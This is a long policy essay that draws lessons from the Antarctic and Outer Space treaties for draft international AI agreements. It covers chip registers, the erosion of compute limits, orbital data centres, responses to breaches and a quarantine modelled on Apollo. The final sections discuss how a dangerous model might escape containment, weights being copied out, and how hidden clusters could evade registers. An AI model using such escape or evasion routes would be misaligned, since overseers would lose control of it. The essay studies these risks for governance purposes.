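The draft agreement would require each country to find all its clusters of more than 16 H100s within 120 days and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, since someone might repair them.

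Such a register could be as incomplete as the Antarctic declarations, but supply-chain tracking provides an independent count to check it against. Several stages of AI chip production depend on very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the specialized memory, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at those factories could count the chips produced and track them to a registered building.

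Suppose factory and sales records show that companies have made ten million chips, while registers and destruction certificates account for 9.9 million. Some of the missing 100,000 chips, 1 percent of the total, would probably be honest mistakes in the records, and some would be in small clusters that nobody has to register. But 100,000 chips could also be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 1,000 chips each.

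The initial count of AI chips would be unreliable, partly because little is known about how many have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China also makes some AI chips of its own, outside the supply chain that Western governments can easily monitor. Software that reports a chip's location could help against smugglers, but owners can refuse to install it and a determined state could probably defeat it.

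The count of AI chips would become more accurate over time, provided that new production stayed under control. Chips usually last only a few years, so the untracked stock would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Missing plutonium, by contrast, remains usable for thousands of years. This is one of the few respects in which AI looks easier to verify than nuclear weapons.

### How a compute limit wears out

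A chip register limits how much computing someone can do in secret, but the amount needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Suppose that better training methods divide the compute needed to reach a given ability by *g* each year. After *t* years, a fixed limit *C* permits a model as capable as one that would need *C* × *g*^*t* today. To keep the permitted ability constant, the limit would have to fall to *C*/*g*^*t*.

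The threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues cite dates from 2024 and may now be too low, because AI systems have begun to help improve training methods. The table below uses *g* = 3 and a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Its last column assumes that 100,000 chips, the low end of the smuggling estimate, are missing from the register.

| Years from now | What a 10^24 run would be worth in today's FLOP | Limit that keeps ability constant | H100s needed for that smaller run in four months | Hidden sites that 100,000 chips could fill |
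|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 33 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 11 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1 or 2 | 81,000 |

After about 20 months, the cluster needed for the smaller run drops below 16 chips, the smallest size the register covers. After just over four years, the limit would have to fall below 10^22 FLOP, a level at which the draft agreement currently requires no report. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, the first point would come in under ten months and the second in two years. If efficiency doubled each year, the first would come in about two years and eight months and the second in about six years and eight months.

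The number of sites becomes unmanageable sooner. On these assumptions, after three months the missing chips could fill more hidden sites than the roughly 1,300 known facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency covers. If monitors counted only sites fast enough to finish in 12 days, there could be 100 such sites at the start and more than 1,300 after about two years and four months. These are upper bounds, because many smuggled chips are surely doing ordinary work in data centres, but monitors would have to investigate without knowing which ones.

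The limit does not have to fall at once, because MIRI set it well below the level it considers dangerous. If a dangerous model would take *D* operations with today's methods, the limit is safe for ln(*D*/*C*)/ln(*g*) years. With *D* at 10^26, a hundred times the limit, that is 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year and two years if they improve tenfold. Nobody knows *D*, so a cautious council would start lowering the limit long before then.

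Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Another such discovery could use up much of the safety margin before the council met. But some improvements may help mainly in very large runs, and if so, small clusters would gain less than the average.

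Old models are a further gap. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. This limit is reasonable, but a hidden site that starts from a downloaded model needs far less compute than the amount assumed in the table.

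Without MIRI's restrictions on research, the agreement would have to cover ordinary home computers within a few years, which Scher and colleagues themselves regard as undesirable and perhaps impossible. But the restrictions would require monitors to look for forbidden ideas, which leave even fewer traces than a small computing cluster.

The procedure for lowering the limit also needs work. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately if there is a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council agrees. Either the United States or China could therefore keep a limit that had become too generous. A better text would lower the limit automatically each year unless the council agreed not to.

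### Data centres in orbit

Companies have started to put AI chips in space, where sunlight is plentiful and data centres don't need planning permission. The first projects were small. China launched the first twelve satellites of a computing network in May 2025. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, and Google announced plans to fly two test satellites by early 2027. But in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres.

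Nobody could build a data centre in orbit in secret, because other countries would track every launch. They could also estimate its maximum computing power from the area of its solar panels. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, and good panels convert roughly 30 percent of it, or about 400 watts. A thousand H100s would therefore need at least 1,750 square metres of panels, about a quarter of a football pitch. An operator could spread the chips over many small satellites and link them by laser, but observers could still add up the area of the panels.

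Trackers could not tell what the chips in an orbiting data centre were computing, just as they could not determine what Cosmos 2553 carried. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and the right to visit Moon bases under Article XII does not extend to orbit. An AI treaty that gave inspectors access to data centres on a country's territory would therefore not cover its data centres in orbit unless the text mentioned them.

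MIRI's draft would rule out orbital data centres almost by accident, because it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments that did not want a ban could require inspection before launch, a step the superpowers left out of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Inspectors would record the chips' serial numbers and install monitoring equipment that reported by radio. That equipment would be hard to repair in orbit, so the treaty would have to specify in advance whether a satellite that stopped reporting must switch off its chips.

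## Responding to breaches without a central authority

Detecting a breach is useful only if someone acts on it, and neither treaty sets a penalty for breaking its main rules. Both leave the response to the other members. The Antarctic Treaty has a procedure for this, but it is slow and the accused state can usually block it. The Outer Space Treaty has almost none, although a country must pay for the damage if its satellite falls on another country.

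### From an inspection report to a dispute

If inspectors at an Antarctic station find what looks like a missile launcher, their report goes to all the Consultative Parties. If they were also checking compliance with the 1991 environmental protocol, the country that runs the station can comment on the report, and the next annual meeting considers the report and any comments before they become public. The report on the American inspection of January 2026 reached the meeting that May, which is about as fast as the procedure allows.

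The meeting can do little if the accused state objects. Under the treaty text registered with the United Nations, a measure takes effect only when every Consultative Party entitled to attend has approved it, with no exception for a state accused of a breach. The other 28 could all declare the launcher illegal, but they could not adopt a binding order to remove it.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty could still act separately. Article X commits each member to "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to ensure that no one does anything in Antarctica contrary to the treaty. This covers countries that never joined. The article does not define "appropriate", but the reference to the Charter rules out most uses of force. Protests, sanctions and an end to shared flights would all qualify.

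Courts are even less help. Article XI of the Antarctic Treaty tells the parties to a dispute to negotiate or agree on another peaceful method, such as arbitration. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if every party consents. Britain had already run into the same limit in 1955, when it asked the court to rule on its Antarctic claims against Argentina and Chile. Neither country accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the court dropped both cases.

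The Antarctic Treaty puts inspectors and exchange scientists under the jurisdiction of their own countries but doesn't settle who has jurisdiction over everyone else, because states that claim territory and states that reject those claims disagree about whose law applies. In practice, governments mostly handle breaches by their own nationals. That may be good enough when a tourist disturbs a penguin colony, but not when a geologist breaks the rules on that government's orders.

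### The Russian seismic surveys

The longest-running test of these arrangements concerns oil and gas. Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral explorer, has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica since 1998, the year the mining ban came into force, using a ship that sends out pulses of sound and records their echoes from the rock layers below. Russia claims to have identified 70 billion tons of hydrocarbons off East Antarctica, or about 500 billion barrels, according to *US Senate chair*, an article by Walters for the South African news site Daily Maverick.

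The environmental protocol bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". Rosgeo told Daily Maverick in 2021 that its surveys were legal science. The claim has some basis, since geologists use the same data to study how the continents separated. The South African government, which has the ship's port of call in Cape Town, also says the work meets scientific standards. Critics note that Rosgeo often describes the surveys in commercial terms. They can also cite the Antarctic strategy that Russia presented to the treaty meeting in 2011, which listed investigating mineral and hydrocarbon resources among its top three aims.

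In 2025, Russian authorities arrested Leonid Pshenichnov, a Ukrainian marine biologist who had helped draft proposals for marine parks. According to an alleged copy of the charge sheet, he was accused of threatening Russia's opportunities to exploit hydrocarbons on the Antarctic continental shelf. If the document is genuine, at least some Russian officials see the surveys as more than science. But Walters saw only a translated copy, and Ukraine's delegation says the charges have since changed.

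Critics disagree about which rule Russia has broken. In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the US Senate's foreign relations committee, accused Russia of commercial exploration in violation of the Antarctic Treaty. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic law at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, calls the work prospecting, an earlier stage than exploration, and says it breaches the protocol but not the treaty.

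Hemmings's distinction matters because the protocol has a much stronger dispute clause. If a disagreement about the mining ban is still unresolved 12 months after one side asks for consultations, either side can send it to arbitration without the other's consent. No state has tried this, and Walters reports that none has even raised the surveys formally at the annual meeting.

Governments may avoid challenging Russia's seismic surveys in court because they fear losing, since a ruling that the surveys were science would make them legal for everyone. They may also want to keep Russia inside the system, or worry about their own research, since other countries have run seismic surveys off Antarctica too. Giving the treaty better courts would not remove any of these reasons.

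The United States tried less direct methods. In June 2023 it led an effort to reaffirm the mining ban at the treaty meeting in Helsinki, and Russia joined in. Just over six months later, the United States imposed energy sanctions on the survey ship. Walters argues that the reaffirmation gave Russia a "fig leaf", and the surveys have apparently continued.

New Zealand has hindered Russia in a different way. *Новая Зеландия остановила практическое сотрудничество с Россией в Антарктике* (Севрюк и Петров, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that New Zealand has stopped practical cooperation with Russia in Antarctica and that limits on logistics have affected the Russian expedition. The Russian embassy told the newspaper that a joint statement on cooperation was still formally in force but no longer relevant. The war in Ukraine is a more likely reason for the break than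 the surveys. The case still shows that a country with a port near Antarctica can make a rival's work there harder without anyone else's consent.

### What consensus blocked in 2026

The Hiroshima meeting in May 2026 shows how the consensus rule can block a measure even when no state is accused of a breach. China "strongly opposed" special protection for the emperor penguin and Russia sided with it, according to the meeting's chair, Hideki Uyama, in GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*. China accepted that the birds were at risk but called the listing premature. The International Union for Conservation of Nature had declared them endangered a month earlier, and the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* describes speculation that this would let China change its mind gracefully. China and Russia had already blocked the listing three years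 in a row by 2024, according to the Wilson Center's *Antarctic Diplomacy BRICS World*.

The applications for Consultative status failed for more complicated reasons. Existing members are supposed to judge only a country's science, but the Lowy Institute found that rivalry between blocs decided the cases of Canada and Belarus, while Türkiye seemed to come close to approval. India argued that all the applicants deserved the status, so the meeting should admit all of them or none, according to Odessa Journal. Yevhen Dykyi, the head of Ukraine's Antarctic centre, NASC, replied that some parties were abusing their vetoes to exert pressure. But NASC itself had announced after an earlier meeting that Ukraine had blocked Belarus for supporting Russia's war.

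The official reasons for refusing consultative status can be thin. Shibata (2024) notes that the record of the 2024 meeting cites "politics" and the quality of its science as the grounds for rejecting Belarus. For Canada, it cites a lack of national activities reported in the EIES, the treaty's online reporting system. Most of the governments judging Canada also had gaps in their EIES reporting. In *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, Ferrada (2026) regards the 2026 outcome as more than a procedural setback.

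The commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean (CCAMLR) also works by consensus and has the same trouble. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, November 2026) reported that the commission had failed to agree on a new protected area for the tenth year running.

ICAS's *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* credits consensus with protecting equality among states, even though it lets a single party block a measure. A veto does less harm if willing states can go ahead without the others. The Lowy Institute's *Protecting emperor penguin* points out that such states can share information, gather evidence and design protected areas for the penguins without anyone's permission. They cannot bind China or Russia that way, but they can do much of the practical work without binding them.

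Requiring consensus makes restrictions hard to add, but it also makes them hard to remove. If a simple majority could amend the Antarctic Treaty, a single vote could end the military ban. Consensus suits a treaty whose main rules were right at the start, but it works poorly for one whose rules need frequent tightening.

### A satellite falls on Canada

The Outer Space Treaty has no annual meeting to discuss breaches and no clause on settling disputes. It relies mainly on holding states responsible for what they launch. Article VI makes states responsible for private operators too, so a government cannot excuse a breach on the grounds that a company committed it. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, or has it launched, is liable for the damage it does to another member.

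Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if it was not at fault, but the victim of damage in orbit has to prove fault. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler 2025), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls proving fault essentially impossible because states have not agreed on what counts as taking proper care in orbit.

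The convention's best-known test began on 24 January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada. The satellite carried a nuclear reactor and scattered radioactive debris over a large, thinly populated area, but no one was hurt. The search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal.

Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. It left out the wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. Negotiations took almost a year to begin and then took three sessions in 1980. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half the claim and about a fifth of the total cost. The agreement, reprinted in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, settled everything connected with the accident without an express admission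 of legal liability.

This was a fairly good result, because a superpower paid a neighbour for an accident without a court order, at a bad moment in the Cold War. But the case was easy in several ways. Nobody could deny whose satellite it was, and the sum was trivial for both governments. Moscow also did not have to give up anything it wanted to keep, and it went on flying reactor satellites for years afterwards.

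Compensation could work the same way for a limited AI accident, such as a system at a jointly monitored facility damaging another country's power grid. The convention's no-fault rule would suit this case well, because victims could rarely show what the developers had done wrong. But tracing the damage to one country's model would be harder than identifying a Soviet reactor. After a catastrophe on the scale that worries supporters of an AI treaty, there might be no one left to pay or receive compensation.

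Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult other states before proceeding if it has reason to think its plans could cause harmful interference with their activities. Any state that fears such interference may also request consultations. The article does not let other states forbid the activity. China consulted no one before it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007, creating thousands of pieces of debris. Other governments protested, but none is known to have formally requested consultations.

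### The case against the space institutions

Several recent critics think these arrangements no longer work. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, argue that the treaty depends on goodwill, has weak enforcement, and now faces unsustainable pressure from governments and companies. They want the law to recognise space as an environment that needs protection. Sandler argues that amending the treaty is politically unrealistic because it has more than 110 parties, and that states have no forum for settling disagreements about what it means. The UN's 2019 guidelines on debris and other hazards are voluntary, and officials at several space agencies told Sandler that they follow them when the benefits seem worth the cost.

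Yet Sandler also describes the space treaties as the only rules that spacefaring nations "universally and consistently observe". The complaint is therefore mostly that the treaties fail to address new problems, and less that states break the old rules. That description fits debris and mining, but it fits the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit less well, given the dispute over Cosmos 2553.

Sandler proposes a regular conference of the treaty's members, who could agree on what its vague terms mean without a formal amendment for each country to ratify. One objection is that annual climate conferences have not stopped emissions from rising. Sandler replies that cutting emissions means rebuilding whole economies, whereas space mainly needs agreed rules, and climate conferences have produced many of these. By this reasoning, an AI treaty would resemble the climate case more than the space one, because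 compliance would be expensive.

The parties to the Antarctic Treaty have held regular meetings since 1961, deciding by consensus. These meetings helped produce the environmental protocol, but they also spent years failing to agree on special protection for the emperor penguin. A regular AI meeting would be worth having because definitions will need constant revision, but its value would depend mainly on its voting rule.

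### Why states have mostly complied

Enforcement is weak in Antarctica, so the simplest explanation for why it still has no missile bases is that states had little to gain from one. The Russian surveys support this view, since Russia went ahead with a doubtful activity that had some possible value and disputed what the rule meant. This is discouraging, but the value was modest and the rule left room for argument, so the case does not show what a government would do if it had much more to gain.

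Reciprocity probably helps protect inspectors' access to stations. A country that turned inspectors away could expect others to close their stations to its own people, and every national programme sometimes needs a neighbour's runway or doctor. Reciprocity protects the mining ban less well, because if Russia drilled, the natural response would be for others to drill too, and few could afford to.

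Concern for reputation has some effect. Russia called its surveys science and joined the 2023 reaffirmation, neither of which it needed to do if it did not care how it looked. China finished its overdue environmental evaluation after American inspectors complained. In both cases, this concern affected words and paperwork more than construction or surveying.

A government's standing also suffers only if others learn what it did. The annual meeting takes place behind closed doors, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Shining a Light on Antarctic Governance* argues that this secrecy may now damage the treaty system's reputation more than openness would. But *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out in less than a month, after Australia, the Netherlands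 and South Korea pushed for more transparency.

The last explanation is that members value their seats. A country that joined after 1959 keeps its vote only while it does substantial research in Antarctica. No country seems to have lost its vote this way, and the condition depends on research rather than compliance, so its effect on compliance is indirect. A government that has spent decades and a lot of money earning a veto over Antarctica's future will not want the treaty to collapse, even if it would like to bend a few of the rules.

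Negotiators of an AI treaty should be careful about copying the Antarctic Treaty's rule that countries joining later earn votes by doing substantial research in Antarctica. If countries earned votes by doing advanced AI research, the treaty would reward the activity it was meant to limit. They could instead earn votes by paying for inspectors or publishing work on safety.

All four explanations are weaker for AI, especially the first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement whose members cannot shut down one another's AI and concludes that reputation would be their main reason to comply. Reputation would matter more if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries that lacked it, which Finke regards as uncertain. A government that expected superintelligence to make it independent of other countries would have little reason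 to protect its reputation.

### What the AI proposals add

Draft AI agreements therefore contain much tougher clauses. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of cheating notifies that country and the Executive Council. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the council can order more monitoring, make that country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

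| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules on a breach | No one; members discuss it, and a court can rule only by consent | No one; states may ask to consult | The Executive Council (the United States and China), unanimously |
| Deadline for a reply | None | None | Five days |
| Consequences in the text | "Appropriate efforts" by each state | Compensation for damage | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action |
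| How a state can leave | After others fail to ratify an amendment, with two years' notice | One year's notice | 12 months' notice, and it must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

The deadlines are a real improvement, but either of the two leading powers could veto a finding against itself, so the sanctions and chip seizures would work only against other countries. Between the two powers, the provisions that need no vote would matter most.

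If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister draft published to accompany a book by two MIRI researchers, instead sets up a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each get a seat, but none has a veto. A majority can approve an inspection, and if the council cannot agree within 24 hours on a change to the technical limits, it votes. This would be far quicker than Hiroshima. It is hard to imagine the United States, China or Russia accepting such a council, since each has guarded its Security Council veto for decades. The version for two powers would be somewhat less able to act but more likely to be signed.

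Both drafts would also deny chips to outsiders. Only members could own the hardware for supervised AI work, so joining would bring a benefit that neither older treaty offers. Denial would be a slow punishment, because a country cut off today would keep the chips it already had, and these could run for years. It would therefore work better on countries that had not yet built much than on the two that had built the most.

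### Stopping first and arguing afterwards

An AI breach may be over within days, whereas an Antarctic dispute can usually wait for the next meeting. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a suspected country has up to five days to reply and then up to 24 hours to admit inspectors, so six days could pass even if the council approved the inspection instantly. In that time, at the training speeds assumed in the draft, a hidden site with 2,000 H100 chips could complete a run at the legal limit.

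One such run would probably not be a disaster, because the limit includes a safety margin. The procedure has time to work against a run a thousand times larger, which would take months even on 100,000 chips. It would fail if a dangerous model turned out to need much less compute than people expect. It would also fail if someone copied the weights before inspectors arrived, because a council can order a country to destroy a model but cannot know that it has found every copy.

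A consensus rule is dangerous if stopping the work requires everyone's agreement, and would be much safer if continuing the work did. The drafts already partly follow this safer rule, since MIRI's agreement requires both powers' inspectors to approve larger training runs, and the 15-member version lets its agency pause a whole class of them. An isolated facility could do the same by letting any member's resident inspectors halt an experiment immediately and having the council decide later whether it could restart.

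Governments would sometimes misuse the power to halt work. The Antarctic vetoes over Canada and Belarus show that states will use whatever procedure is available to punish an enemy. A country falling behind in AI might halt a rival's harmless experiment just to catch up. Limiting each country to a few unexplained halts a year would help. A needless month's delay is tolerable at a facility for dangerous research but much less so at a data centre that hospitals depend on, so the rule should apply only to the most dangerous work.

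Some proposals would extend the idea to all large clusters. Finke describes a scheme in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development there by withholding it. Scher and colleagues mention switches with which the United States and China could permanently shut down each other's clusters. A temporary halt seems the better threat. A government might withhold a key for a week over a late declaration, but nobody would expect it to destroy a rival's whole chip stock for that. Neither the keys nor the switches would affect chips hidden at an undeclared site.

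### Letting members leave

Exit clauses affect compliance too, because a government that cannot leave lawfully may cheat instead. The Antarctic Treaty makes leaving difficult. Since 1991, any Consultative Party has been able to call a conference to review the treaty. If that conference approves an amendment that has not come into force within two years, a member may give notice and leave two years later. This process would take more than four years, and no one has started it. The Outer Space Treaty lets any member leave a year after giving notice, without a reason, and none has done so. The difference between the clauses has therefore had no visible effect, probably because neither treaty has required its members to give up much.

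Finke recommends letting members of an AI treaty withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement begins building a data centre big enough for it to catch up with the leaders. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time it opened. Four months is short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had a shorter notice period.

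Scher and colleagues propose a 12-month withdrawal period in which the departing country would have to remove its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, so it would gain little freedom by leaving. A government that left to build advanced AI would be unlikely to comply. The clause would mainly help the other members, who could treat a refusal as an early sign of the government's intentions and then turn to Article XII.

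### Would the threat of force help?

Article XII of the MIRI agreement lets a member act on "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. The member can sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips, or destroy them in a military strike. Except in emergencies, it must try sanctions and other measures first. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the action was measured.

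Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, so it is better to set out the limits in advance. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. A clear warning might prevent a war caused by miscalculation. But a state can't strike a secret laboratory without knowing where it is, and the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, because a country whose data centres had just been bombed would decide for itself whether the attack was measured.

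The Iranian case also supports the opposite conclusion. Iran belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the facilities attacked included sites that international inspectors monitored. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors the month after the June strikes. At a conference on the treaty in May 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) said that American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded sites had dealt the non-proliferation regime "a severe blow". Russia is not a neutral source, since it seized a Ukrainian nuclear power station under the same safeguards in 2022. Even so, other governments will have noticed that declaring a site did not protect it, and that North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, has not been attacked.

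A small country could see an AI register as a list of targets. Article XII partly addresses this by also applying to countries that don't join, so staying out would give the country no legal protection and would cut off its access to chips. Whether that is enough depends on how much it trusts the enforcing powers. A rule against striking a declared site while inspectors have full access would make joining safer and give governments a strong reason to maintain that access.

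The United States and China have less to fear from the clause, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. They might sign for that reason, but the threat of bombing would then do little to restrain the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Cyber sabotage is more plausible between them, though at a monitored site it might disable the inspectors' instruments along with the chips.

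## Keeping dangerous material inside

Every response to a breach works better if the dangerous model is still inside the facility. The Antarctic and space treaties are only partial precedents for keeping it there, because demilitarization keeps weapons out of a place, whereas a quarantine keeps something in. If a government landed troops in Antarctica, others could press it to withdraw them, and little would have changed once they left, but nobody can recall a model's files after a stranger has copied them.

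A quarantine has to hold all the time. If a barrier has a 1 percent chance of failing each month, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70 percent.

Even the Antarctic rules that look most like a quarantine are about keeping things out of Antarctica. For example, the 1991 environmental protocol required countries to remove their sledge dogs by April 1994, partly for fear that the dogs would infect seals. The Outer Space Treaty is a more useful precedent for containment because it also covers what people bring back to Earth.

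### The duty not to contaminate

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to avoid adverse changes on Earth. Specialists call the first danger forward contamination (microbes from Earth reaching another world) and the second back contamination (alien microbes reaching Earth). The treaty does not define "harmful" or list the precautions a state must take.

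The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, fills this gap with a planetary protection policy. COSPAR says its expert panel is the only international mechanism set up in response to Article IX. It calls the policy a voluntary standard, but the policy has global support, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* (2026). Self-interest is probably one reason, since a space agency that carried bacteria to Mars might ruin its own search for life there. AI companies have a similar interest in guarding their commercially valuable weights, but less interest in preventing harm that would fall mostly on other people.

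The COSPAR (2024) version of the policy also cites Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to make clear that private missions count. In 2019 a privately funded Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, tiny and very hardy animals. An American foundation had put them in its part of the cargo without telling the lander's operators. The tardigrades almost certainly did no harm, but a government cannot supervise a private mission's cargo if it does not know what is aboard.

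### The Apollo quarantine

Current rules divide missions that return to Earth into unrestricted ones, from places where nobody expects life, and restricted ones, whose cargo must stay contained. In *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, Ray counts Apollo 11 as the first restricted return.

The US National Academy of Sciences warned in 1960 about back contamination, the carrying of organisms from space to Earth, as did the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1962. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001) reports that NASA took little notice until a senator asked about it in 1963. Most scientists thought life on the Moon was very unlikely. In March 1966 a senior NASA official told Congress that the chance of bringing back something deadly was one in a hundred million, and later that year he said it was one in a billion. Neither figure was based on any measurement of lunar life,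 and estimates of the danger from superintelligence have much the same weakness.

NASA's plans grew from a clean room ten feet square into the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, a large building in Houston. Geologists wanted the building to keep earthly dirt off the moon rocks, while biologists wanted it to keep any lunar germs in. Because air flows from high pressure to low, the geologists needed high pressure around the rocks and the biologists needed low pressure. NASA chose low pressure.

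On the way home, the astronauts vacuumed Moon dust from the cabin while filters cleaned the air. After they splashed down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969, swimmers passed isolation suits through the hatch and disinfected the area around it. A helicopter took the crew to the aircraft carrier Hornet, where they entered a sealed trailer. The trailer traveled by ship to Pearl Harbor, by aircraft to Houston, and by truck to the laboratory. The crew stayed there behind a biological barrier while technicians exposed plants and animals to lunar material. The tests found no germs, so NASA released the crew on 11 August, 21 days after they had first touched Moon dust. NASA began sending samples to outside scientists a month later.

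The quarantine was weakest at sea, where the capsule vented its air and the crew opened the hatch. Microbes could have escaped before anyone reached the trailer. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said that if the capsule had carried organisms able to reproduce in the sea, "we would have been toast". Public health officials had wanted the ship to lift the capsule out of the water unopened, or at least for NASA to filter the air. NASA answered that the capsule was too heavy to lift safely with the crew inside, and that filters would make the cabin dangerously hot and stuffy. These were good reasons, but they resulted from a design NASA had chosen before it took quarantine seriously.

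Failures also occurred in the laboratory, where gloves tore and equipment leaked. Carter counts two breaks in containment, which put six workers into quarantine. The historian Dagomar Degroot later found a worse record. *Cosmic luck*, Scoles's article on his research, reports that 24 workers were exposed. The plan also allowed a seriously ill astronaut to go to hospital, which would have let the person most likely to be infected out of quarantine.

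NASA knew about many of the weaknesses beforehand. Inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in the laboratory in late 1968. In a rehearsal the following March, no part of it could finish its work without a break in containment. One engineer suggested testing the building with the germ that causes Q fever, which makes people ill but rarely kills them. NASA managers and the committee overseeing the quarantine objected, since a leak might have sickened much of Houston. Officials signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before splashdown, and no one had checked that NASA had made the changes it promised.

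The committee could do little about this. It included the public health and agriculture agencies, but in 1967 they had agreed to take no action that might affect the Moon programme unless every member recommended it. NASA was a member, so it had a veto over its own regulators. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist on the committee, complained that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop". Hamish Hobbs, who directs AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, made a similar remark to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, saying that even the staff of AI laboratories "feel powerless to control the pace of change".

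Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed", as quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*. He says NASA assured the public that its precautions were exhaustive while its own reviewers were finding serious faults. Carter thinks the laboratory worked well on the whole, but calls it debatable whether it could have held real lunar germs. Christopher Kraft, a leading flight controller, thought the quarantine was "politically mandatory" nonsense.

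Kraft was right about the Moon, but the cargo's harmlessness is no evidence that the quarantine worked. Degroot's verdict is more convincing, because even a perfect laboratory in Houston could not have contained anything that escaped when the hatch was opened in the Pacific. An AI facility should therefore have its barriers working before anyone designs the experiments, and its safety officials should be able to stop the work without the project's consent. The Q fever problem would be harder to solve, because a full test of the barriers would need a model as good at escaping as the one they were built to hold, and that model would itself be dangerous.

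### Plans for samples from Mars

Plans to bring samples back from Mars use robots, which avoids the worst Apollo problem, having to weigh the crew's safety against keeping the hatch sealed. COSPAR's guidelines require the mission to "break the chain of contact" with Mars, so nothing exposed to Martian material may reach Earth unless it is sealed in or sterilised. Samples must then stay in a secure laboratory until scientists have sterilised them or tested them for life and other hazards.

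The guidelines also call for approval before launch, before the spacecraft leaves Mars, and before it is committed to entering the Earth's atmosphere. If the seal looks doubtful, controllers can steer the capsule away from Earth. The Apollo committee didn't have that option, because it would have meant leaving three astronauts in space.

An AI facility could copy these stages by requiring separate approval to train a model, to run it, and to let any of its work out of the building. At each point, the safe choice would be not to proceed, and to leave the weights in storage or destroy them.

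These plans are better than Apollo's, but no one has tried them. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to keep funding NASA's existing sample-return programme, while China aims to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, in about 2028. If the United States tries to catch up, the schedule pressure of the 1960s could return.

### What an AI facility would have to hold

Lunar dust was a single physical substance, but an AI facility would have to contain several kinds of things, and a barrier that stops one may not stop another.

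| What must stay inside | How it could leave | Main kind of barrier | What others could do after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | On a storage drive, over a network or through a supplier | No outside network, searches at the exits, limits on outgoing data | Destroy known copies, but never be sure of finding them all |
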